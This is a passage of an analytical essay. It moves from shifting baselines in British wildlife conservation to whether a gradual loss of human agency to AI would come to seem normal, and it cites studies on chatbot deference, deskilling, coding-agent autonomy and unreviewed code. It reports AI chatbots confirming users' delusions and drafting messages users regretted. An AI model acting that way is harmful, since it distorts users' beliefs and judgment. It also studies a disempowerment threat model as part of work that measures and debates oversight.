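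That is an ambitious target, but 1993 was just the year the counting scheme became large enough to be useful, and dormice had already been declining for a long time. A fixed baseline year prevents further slippage but makes earlier losses part of the official baseline. It can even make a loss look like a gain. Scopes and colleagues mention that several hunted mammals in North America have increased since 1970 but decreased since 1850. Reporting the change from more than one baseline year guards against this, as long as the older figure exists.

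Another option is to ask a yes-or-no question. Whether a lake froze, for example, impressed Liu and colleagues' participants more than temperatures did. Conservation law similarly treats a species' status as either favourable or unfavourable. British agencies class any decline of more than 1 per cent a year as unfavourable. The dormouse's status has therefore been unfavourable throughout its long decline, under both of the statistical models that gave it different Red List categories.

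Such a simple label cannot show which species need help first, because one that loses 2 per cent of its numbers a year gets the same label as one that loses 20 per cent. If most species fail year after year, people may also get used to the word "unfavourable", just as they got used to unusual weather.

### Talk between generations

Older people can tell younger ones what a place was like. *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation* cites research on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Bonaire, where fishers kept an accurate idea of past abundance because their communities handed down stories of great catches. Scuba divers on the same reefs had not heard these stories and thought the reefs were healthier than they were. The two groups differ in other ways, since fishers depend on the catch and divers may visit only the best sites, but this is the result we would expect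 if stories preserve a baseline. Gilchrist and colleagues want public funding for exchanges between generations in the national parks.

Some writers also recommend such talk for personal amnesia, which it cannot cure. A man who has forgotten how the river used to look will pass his mistake on to his granddaughter, who cannot correct him because she never saw the earlier river. She may trust his false account more because he was a witness. A friend his age with a better memory might help, but an old photograph or logbook would be more reliable. Conversation can also pass on accounts of a decline that never happened, as the widespread belief in moral decline suggests.

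### Places people can visit

A restored wood or a marine reserve lets people experience something closer to an earlier state. This corrective best answers Kahn, who thinks that information alone will not change what feels normal. According to Gilchrist and colleagues, residents near the River Otter in Devon, where beavers returned in a five-year trial, said that they enjoyed their walks more and felt "excited" and "privileged". This is encouraging, but it does not show that residents came to regard a river without beavers as damaged.

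A Scottish case that Jones describes comes closer to supporting the theory. Local people strongly opposed restoring woodland on a moor, but a generation later they stopped the same trees from being harvested. Their standard had apparently risen as the woodland grew. But this may only show that people grow attached to whatever surrounds them, in which case they would have defended the moor just as firmly if it had never been planted. Someone still has to decide what to restore before people can get used to it.

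### Which past to choose

No past state is the correct one, which is the main objection to using history to set targets. People have affected the British Isles for at least 40,000 years, since a time when elephants and rhinoceroses lived there. A campaigner who wants to restore the Britain of 1700, or of the last ice age, has chosen that date because of what Britain contained then, and cannot use the historical record to show that it was better than the Britain of 1950. Soga and Gaston accept that there is no universally desirable baseline, and some ecologists would stop using baselines altogether.

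Toryn Whitehead and Darragh Hare apply the point to Scotland in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025). Both animals disappeared from Scotland centuries ago, and some conservationists want to bring them back. Whitehead and Hare argue that the long absence has allowed each side of the debate to imagine the animals in its own way. Supporters of reintroduction imagine a harmonious past and expect predators to solve Scotland's deer problem, although lynx alone would probably not reduce deer numbers much. Opponents often cite Norway, where sheep roam with little supervision and each wolf kills an average of 34 farm animals a year. In Sweden, which protects its livestock better, the average is 0.85.

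In this dispute, the idea of shifting baselines can itself mislead people, because it can be used to dismiss sheep farmers who prefer the present landscape as suffering from amnesia. Whitehead and Hare warn against using the syndrome in this way to promote "nostalgic" landscapes based on anecdote. Medieval accounts of wolves are also unreliable, because most were written by landowners, who had an interest in exterminating the animals. The shepherds who lived beside the wolves were usually illiterate.

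The objection is right that history cannot supply a target. But managers who ignore history still use a baseline, often the year counting began, without comparing it with anything else. Other people can challenge a choice that is made openly. A government that knows about the halibut of 1840 may still prefer cheap plaice, and its critics can argue that it is wrong. If nobody knows about the halibut, the question never comes up. In the Oceana interview, Monbiot similarly said that recognising a baseline can inform a policy but is not itself a policy.

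The reply works only if the people who stand to lose take part in the choice. In a 2020 poll of 1,071 people, 52 per cent supported a trial release of lynx in Scotland and 19 per cent opposed it, and campaigners took this to mean that the public wanted lynx. The question began with the cost of controlling deer and did not mention any benefits of deer management or the risk to sheep. In January 2025 somebody illegally released four lynx in the Cairngorms, which gave farmers another reason to think that others would decide for them.

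Whitehead and Hare recommend long, patient discussion in which rural people help decide what the land is for, with or without large predators. They doubt that better data would settle the quarrel, because it is largely about who controls the land. Their example from the Pyrenees shows how a false account of the past can make such a quarrel worse. The authorities brought bears back in 1996 without giving farmers a say, and later paid for shepherds to guard the flocks. They presented the shepherding as the return of a lost tradition, but it worked very differently from the old system, and the farmers resented being told that it was their own.

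## What a gradual loss of human agency to AI would consist of, and what has been measured

The Pyrenean farmers had lost some of their say in how their hills were run. Some researchers expect people to lose influence far more widely as individuals, companies and governments hand over one task after another to AI.

Human agency is people's capacity to form their own judgments, act on them and influence the institutions that govern them. It can decline at one level and not at another. A hospital's doctors might keep all their skills while its managers let software decide who gets a bed, or the doctors might forget how to read scans while people still make every important decision about running the hospital.

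| Level | What people could lose | What would show a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Skill and independent judgment | They do worse without AI than they did before they used it |
| Organizations | Human control over what the organization does | Staff can no longer check or overrule the AI |
| Society | Public influence over the economy, culture and the state | Institutions respond less to what people want |

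Delegating a task to AI becomes a loss of agency when people can no longer take the task back, or can't tell whether the AI is doing it well. A shopkeeper who hires an accountant hasn't lost agency in this way, because he can still read the accounts, ask questions and find another accountant.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI seeks power and there is no sudden leap in what AI can do. Other accounts of an AI catastrophe usually describe a sudden takeover by a system that turns against people.

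Kulveit and colleagues first explain why the economy, culture and the state provide much of what people want, though far from perfectly. In their view, people influence these institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, but more because the institutions have always needed people to make them work. Companies need staff and customers, ideologies need living believers to spread them, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

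AI could remove the need for human labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI could do nearly all mental work, displaced workers would have few other jobs to move to. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. People would then lose influence both as workers and as consumers. A strike achieves little if the employer can do without the strikers, and people without wages have little spending power to influence what gets produced. Pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, so people could lose a great deal of influence.

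Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens and can therefore give them less attention. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. It might also have automated police and soldiers, which would never refuse an order.

The paper argues that relying on one institution to correct another can simply move the problem from one to the other. For example, if wages disappeared, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue.

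The paper describes two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials, which could end in human extinction.

Institutions that no longer need people might still serve them. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. The second answer also suggests a remedy, since strong institutions might survive if people built them before the need for human work disappeared.

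*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for a different assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a few essential tasks, those people could gain bargaining power. Early signs might not show whether people were losing influence. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, for example, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

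AI could also strengthen people's influence. An assistant that faithfully served its user could explain a proposed law or negotiate with a landlord, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their possible remedies. But they argue that it isn't enough for each AI to do what its owner wants. Every company's AI might follow instructions while competition pushed all the companies to employ fewer people. Pollution can build up in the same way, even though every manager fully controls their own factory.

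### Deference to a chatbot

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, to look for disempowerment in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. By its definition, a conversation is disempowering if it leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

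The researchers could rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include Claude confirming a user's delusion, passing moral judgment on a user's partner, and writing personal messages that the user seems to send word for word. Claude itself rated the conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's, although that is a lenient test on such a short scale.

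Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent about software development. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

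The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. People may have started confiding more in Claude, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Users may therefore be satisfied with conversations that misled them, which matters because AI companies use people's ratings in training. However, when the team tested one of Anthropic's models of user preferences on 360 invented prompts, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

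The study provides evidence of deference and of some harm, but not of a lasting loss of judgment. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the same person had made better decisions a year earlier. They also had no figures from before chatbots. People have long asked friends and astrologers for advice about writing to a former partner, but nobody counted how often they followed it.

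### Skills with and without AI

Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A doctor's ability to notice what a machine has missed matters more, because without it the doctor cannot check the machine.

Endoscopists use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced such a system with the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also reports these figures.

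The two groups of patients may have differed, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

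| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The inexperienced group's apparent gain almost vanished after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. But the results make it less likely that every doctor who uses AI loses skill, at least after about a hundred examinations with it.

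Even if the Polish result is right, patients could still benefit overall. In two randomized trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas by 9 and 14 percentage points. If doctors lose 6 points whenever they work without AI, patients as a whole still benefit as long as it is available for more than about 30 to 40 per cent of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. But doctors can become less capable on their own while the service improves, which leaves the service dependent on AI.

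Keeping one's own judgment can also lead to worse decisions. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. But Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled doctors even though they had been trained to use such systems critically.

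Beginners may never acquire the skill at all. Like young fishers who never saw the old catches, they have no earlier level of skill to compare with their present one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils practise maths. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

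Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar drawback among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). In their experiment, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not work significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

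Some training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it, though only six doctors took part.

These experiments measured learning over hours or weeks, and their results depended on how people used the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that AI companies' usage records show people using skills they already have, but not whether newcomers are acquiring those skills. So no one has yet measured whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

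### Delegation at work

The best data on delegation come from software development, where programmers use AI agents that write and run code and leave records of their actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

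Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does after one instruction) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the shift still leaves far fewer points at which a person has to agree. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction led to about ten actions. At that rate, someone who approved every action would make about 1,000 decisions per 100 instructions, while an experienced user who approved nothing in advance would interrupt about nine times.

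The figures for new and experienced users may also come from different kinds of people. Those who distrust the agent may stop using it before their 750th session, which would make trust seem to grow with experience even if no one's trust changed.

In the second Anthropic study, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Users with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction, and their sessions succeeded more often. Heavy delegation therefore need not mean that people are losing control, since those who delegate most may be best able to judge the result. Claude did the classifying in this study too, and the averages cannot show whether people's share of the decisions is shrinking.

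*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The 802 developers in the study roughly reached the target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes.

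Reviewers could not keep up. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. But the total number of changes had more than tripled, so the percentages hide an increase in human work. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the approximate numbers are:

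| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes no human reviewed grew ninefold. The company's target measured only output, so it did not reflect this increase in unreviewed changes.

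The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This suggests that quality had not suddenly collapsed, but it is weak evidence about faults that nobody had found yet. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the study cannot establish exactly how much of the extra output AI caused. It does document a fall in the share of work that people check. To show that the company had lost control of its code, researchers would have to test whether its developers could still understand and repair that code without AI.

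### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is delegating some prescription renewals to AI in planned steps. In December 2025 the state began a trial in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial covered 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers and some others, and a human doctor had to write the first prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the AI will not issue new prescriptions or change anyone's treatment. People oversee the early renewals, but Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system will eventually work alone unless it refers a case to a human. Even then, a Doctronic doctor will appear as the prescriber, a pharmacy specialist told Drug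 Topics (2026).

Each step reduces supervision, but there are good reasons for this approach. Utah announced the steps in advance, the AI is not allowed to handle addictive drugs, and the early reviews can reveal problems before the AI works alone.

The more cases such reviews cover, the rarer the mistakes they are likely to catch. Suppose a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3 per cent of patients, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 100. If the rate were about 0.6 per cent, the chance of seeing none among all 500 would be similar.

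The doctor's job in this example also changes. At first the doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, but later the job is mainly to estimate how often the AI gets things wrong. Suppose the AI later treats 200 patients a week and gets two of them wrong, and a doctor checks 20 cases chosen at random each week. Over ten weeks, there is an 88 per cent chance that the doctor will see at least one mistake, but the AI will have made 20, and on average 18 of them will have gone unchecked.

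So far, Utah has delegated some prescribing without a loss of human agency. Human doctors still write every first prescription, and Drug Topics describes the Doctronic trial as a 12-month demonstration. The delegation would become a loss if doctors who only checked samples could no longer recognise a bad prescription, or if patients came to depend on the service and too few doctors remained to replace it.

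### What nobody has measured about society

The argument for gradual disempowerment is mostly about society as a whole, where there is the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much of the most popular culture is still made by people, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They report no results for these measures, and they acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people.

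The studies of chatbots, doctors and programmers cannot show how much influence citizens have over their government, because workers' skills and their political influence can vary independently. For example, a country could have highly skilled workers whose votes no longer made much difference.

The share of economic output that goes to workers is one of the few relevant figures with a long history, but it is a poor measure of human agency. If it began to fall by 0.2 percentage points a year, with random variation of about one point from year to year, the trend would take about 11 years to detect by the rule used for declines in fish stocks. Even then, researchers could not tell from the figure who had gained the influence that workers had lost. The money might be going to human shareholders, who would have more say than before.

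## Whether a gradual loss of agency to AI would come to seem normal

No statistic yet shows whether people are losing influence over society, so for now they would have to notice such a loss for themselves. Research on fisheries, weather and vanished animals gives some reason to doubt that they would. Applied to AI, it becomes an argument with five premises:

| Premise | Closest evidence from other fields |
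|---|---|
| People lose agency in small steps | Dormouse numbers in Britain fell by about 6 per cent a year |
| Each step is hard to notice or easy to justify | Detecting a trend in an animal population took 16 years of counts on average; NASA's engineers found reasons to accept each new level of damage to the shuttle's seals |
| People's standard of normal follows the change | Americans stopped remarking on unusual cold once it had recurred for about five years |
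| Those who remember the earlier state leave or forget it | Over 70 per cent of Yangtze fishers who started after 1996 had never heard of the paddlefish |
| A lower standard weakens resistance | Okinawans who had not noticed their reefs declining were willing to pay less to protect them |

If all five premises hold for AI, people will gradually accept a loss of agency they would have refused had it come all at once. The evidence is weakest for the last premise, because the Okinawan result is only a correlation and a study of English reserve managers found no similar effect.

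The argument can hold without some of its premises. Quinn's self-torturer ends up in agony even though he remembers his earlier state and judges it by the same standard, because each step looks worth taking. The argument also doesn't need both a shifted standard and a lost memory, since either one removes the past from the comparison. But it does require a real loss of agency. If people can delegate work to AI without losing agency, getting used to AI is no more worrying than getting used to electric light.

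### Small steps

*The Comfort Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people rarely hand over a whole activity at once. They let one program suggest a paragraph, another fill in routine code and a third email colleagues and book the next meeting. The essay includes a simple model of what happens to a skill, in which a person loses a share d of it each day by delegating and regains a share g by practising. Its figures fit this rule, with full skill equal to 1:

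skill tomorrow = skill today × (1 − d) + g × (1 − skill today)

The skill settles at g / (d + g). If d is 3 per cent and g is 1 per cent, that is 25 per cent of full skill, and doubling the practice raises it only to 40 per cent. At those rates the skill would fall below half within four weeks, which anyone would notice. If both rates were a hundred times smaller, the skill would still settle at 25 per cent but would take about seven and a half years to fall below half. The model therefore allows for a loss too gradual for people to notice, but whether that happens depends on rates that nobody has measured and that the essay describes as uncertain.

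The spread of AI across a whole population is easy to see. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026. A change in the question's wording may account for some of the rise. But chance alone would rarely move a survey of 5,119 people by more than about two points, so a rise of eight points a year shows up almost at once. Some organizations have also taken large, public steps, as when the software company told its developers to double their output and Utah announced its prescription trial.

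The growth of AI use is easier to see than a decline in noisy fish counts. Its effects on people's skill and control could still be hidden, because a survey of chatbot use does not measure them.

### What people notice about their own use

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 2,691 participants to study how well people judge their use of AI on small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In the first experiment, people who only read the tasks said they would use AI for 33 per cent of them, while people who did the tasks with a chatbot available used it for 47 per cent. For five of the tasks, an average of about 2 per cent of the first group expected to use AI, but between 21 and 54 per cent of the second group used it.

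People also overestimated how much time AI saved them. In the second experiment, they expected it to save about 56 seconds a task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and on the easier tasks it made people about ten seconds slower. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for the others, and were more inclined to believe it saved time.

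This is the closest evidence that a step towards relying on AI can be hard to notice and easy to justify. Because the assignment was random, the third experiment also shows that using AI led people to use it more. But it covered a single session, and a chatbot on the screen may tempt people in a way they do not foresee when they only read about a task. Asking a chatbot to add two numbers is also not a loss of agency.

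People may also report their past use more accurately than they predict their future use. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 37 participants said they had not used the AI assistant available to them, and according to the chat logs, about 84 per cent of them had never sent it a message.

Judging one's own skill seems to be harder. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people used AI to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Their error concerned performance with AI, but people can also misjudge what they can do alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that students who had practised with unrestricted chatbot access did not recognise their later decline in an exam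 without it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) compared how fast people solved logic puzzles with AI and then without it. A prediction based on their speed with AI overestimated their later speed without it by 0.22 correct answers a minute, or about 6 per cent. People who had asked for help later averaged 3.42 correct answers a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but weaker players may have been more likely to ask. The study also assigned people to conditions with or without AI. Those who could get help easily improved less than those who had none, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

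### Feeling more capable

Relying on AI can be easy to justify because it often makes people feel more capable. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Most felt that AI had given them more power to shape their lives. A father in Singapore said it had taught him enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians were any good.

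Errors did little to change their habits. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors and discovered ten hours before the meeting that it had produced nothing. She wrote the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot, because she thought it had helped her far more in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult.

Many participants also worried about becoming dependent, but they thought the benefits outweighed the risk. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Researchers from Google, which makes a chatbot, led the study, and they recruited only people who used AI every day, which excluded anyone who had given it up because of such worries.

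*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that designing AI for immediate empowerment and convenience can obscure a gradual change in people's agency. The interviews are consistent with this, but they took place over only three months and did not test what anyone could do without AI.

Some people notice that they depend on AI and still carry on. Marvin Starominski-Uehara, who teaches at Temple University Japan, writes in *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026) that many students slide into dependence without realising it. He is most disturbed by the students who do realise it and feel unable to stop. One feels "stupid" when writing alone. The essay is one teacher's opinion and contains no data, but if these students are typical, telling people about their dependence will not be enough to end it.

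### Whether the standard of normal is moving

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans nearly every year how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
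| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Overall, concern about AI has stayed level since 2023, and among adults under 30 it is still rising. If people were getting used to AI as they get used to repeated cold, we might expect their concern to fade. It has clearly fallen only among those aged 50–64, who have not become noticeably more excited about AI.

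But a steady share of concerned people does not show that their standard has stayed the same, because a steady change never seems any larger to people who compare it with recent years. As chatbot use rose from 33 to 49 per cent, people with a fixed standard might have grown more concerned, while people with a shifting one might have given much the same answer each time. The question is about "increased use", which encourages people to compare the present with the recent past. The survey also measures how many people are concerned but not how strongly, so it could miss people who were already concerned becoming more or less so.

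Surveys about particular decisions would be more useful. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults that covered eight medical tasks. For translation, 26 per cent were open to AI working alone, 52 per cent wanted a person to do a final review, and 12 per cent wanted no AI at all. For decisions on insurance claims, 5 per cent would let AI decide alone and 46 per cent wanted no AI at all. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, while 30 per cent were comfortable with it.

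These answers could serve as a baseline, since Pew can ask the same questions again in five years. So far, the comparison over time covers how people expect AI to affect patients' health. Overall opinion has barely changed since 2022 because age groups moved in opposite directions. The share of under-30s who expect worse health rose from 29 to 45 per cent, while the share of people over 65 who expect better health rose by 8 points to 42 per cent.

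Even a repeated survey would be hard to interpret. Suppose the share of people who want AI kept out of insurance decisions falls from 46 to 30 per cent. People may have got used to AI, or AI may have become better at the job. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by describing an imaginary system with a fixed error rate and asking in each survey whether it should decide claims. If acceptance of that system rose over the years, better performance could not be the reason.

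### Who will remember

Nearly every adult alive today remembers life before chatbots, so generational amnesia has barely begun. The youngest adults in the surveys also differ from the young fishers who took a depleted sea for granted. They use chatbots more than older people do, yet Gottfried and colleagues report that 48 per cent of them expect AI to harm society, compared with 35 per cent of people over 65. Their concern may be more about work than human control, since 73 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

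Children may grow up with a different standard from their elders. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that older adults distinguish more firmly between people and machines, while younger adults have known talking software since childhood and so have less far to shift. This is a hypothesis about whether people think AI has a mind, not about who should make decisions.

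Peter Kahn, who proposed environmental generational amnesia, has also studied children and robots. For *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), he and his colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 play with a humanoid robot, which an experimenter then shut in a closet despite its scripted protests. Most of the children believed the robot had feelings and could be a friend, but the 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger ones did. As with fishers interviewed at a single date, the gap could mean that children outgrow the belief or that those born later hold it more strongly.

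In an earlier experiment, Kahn and colleagues (2008) tested whether adults benefit from a technological substitute for nature. Ninety people did mildly stressful tasks in an office with a window onto a natural scene, a large screen showing the same scene live, or a blank wall. Their heart rates recovered faster with the window than with the wall, but the screen was no better than the wall. People who came to accept the screen as normal would still go without the window's benefit. The same could happen with advice from a machine, but the experiment did not test that.

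Memory can disappear much faster from a workplace than from a population. If 15 per cent of an organization's staff leave each year and newcomers replace them, then five years after it adopts AI, over half the staff will never have worked there without it. In Harbin's new town, how long people had known the place mattered more than their age. Similarly, a 50-year-old who joins a claims office in 2031 may know as little about how it used to decide cases as a school-leaver who joins at the same time.

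### From a lower standard to weaker resistance

No study seems to have tested whether people who are used to AI making decisions object less when it takes over more of them. People can object without changing what they do. Between 61 and 65 per cent of Americans in every age group say AI is advancing too quickly, yet chatbot use keeps rising in every group. A German participant in the study by Beacock and colleagues described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. She hadn't accepted it as normal, but she didn't think she could stop it. Others may remember exactly what they have given up and still not object, because they are comfortable or better off.

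The comparison with nature may understate this part of the problem. Fishers can still vote, protest and go to court after a fish stock collapses, but people who lose agency lose some of the means of getting it back. Citizens might remember perfectly how their government used to respond to them and still be unable to make it do so again, so the loss could be permanent even if nobody came to see it as normal.

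### When change is faster than memory

People's baselines for nature shift over years. Americans judged unusual cold mainly by the weather of the previous two to eight years, Yangtze fishing communities lost track of the paddlefish in about a decade, and one generation takes decades to replace another. AI is changing far faster. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system completes about half the time, based on how long they take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, a roughly tenfold increase in a year.

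The effect of such speed depends on how quickly people's expectations follow. Suppose that what feels normal is the level of L months ago, and that the length of task doubles every D months. Then

present level / level that feels normal = 2^(L/D)

| How far expectations lag | Present level compared with normal, if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
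| 3.6 months | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times |

The ratio stays the same while the growth continues, but it is enormous unless expectations reset within weeks. If people's expectations adjust as slowly as they do for weather, rapid progress should keep astonishing anyone who follows it.

Even specialists' expectations can lag behind AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast that the best systems would manage software tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five at the time. By early March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. By November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although on a new and harder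 set of tasks. Anyone can compare Cotra's written forecast with what happened, but people who keep no record of their expectations may later believe that they expected it all along.

What AI can do in tests also differs from what people hand over to it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times what Google had. At OpenAI, the length also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The extrapolations are estimates, and real tasks are messier than test problems, so a gap is not surprising. But if everyday work changes much more slowly than test results, the public could be amazed by AI's abilities while barely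 noticing a gradual change in who makes decisions at banks or hospitals.

Fast change could also shorten the period of public concern, because people's sense of what is normal catches up once the change stops. If AI advances in a burst and then slows down, people might pay intense attention to it for a few years and then take for granted whatever arrangements remained. If so, the best time to set limits is while the change still seems strange.

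### Public attention

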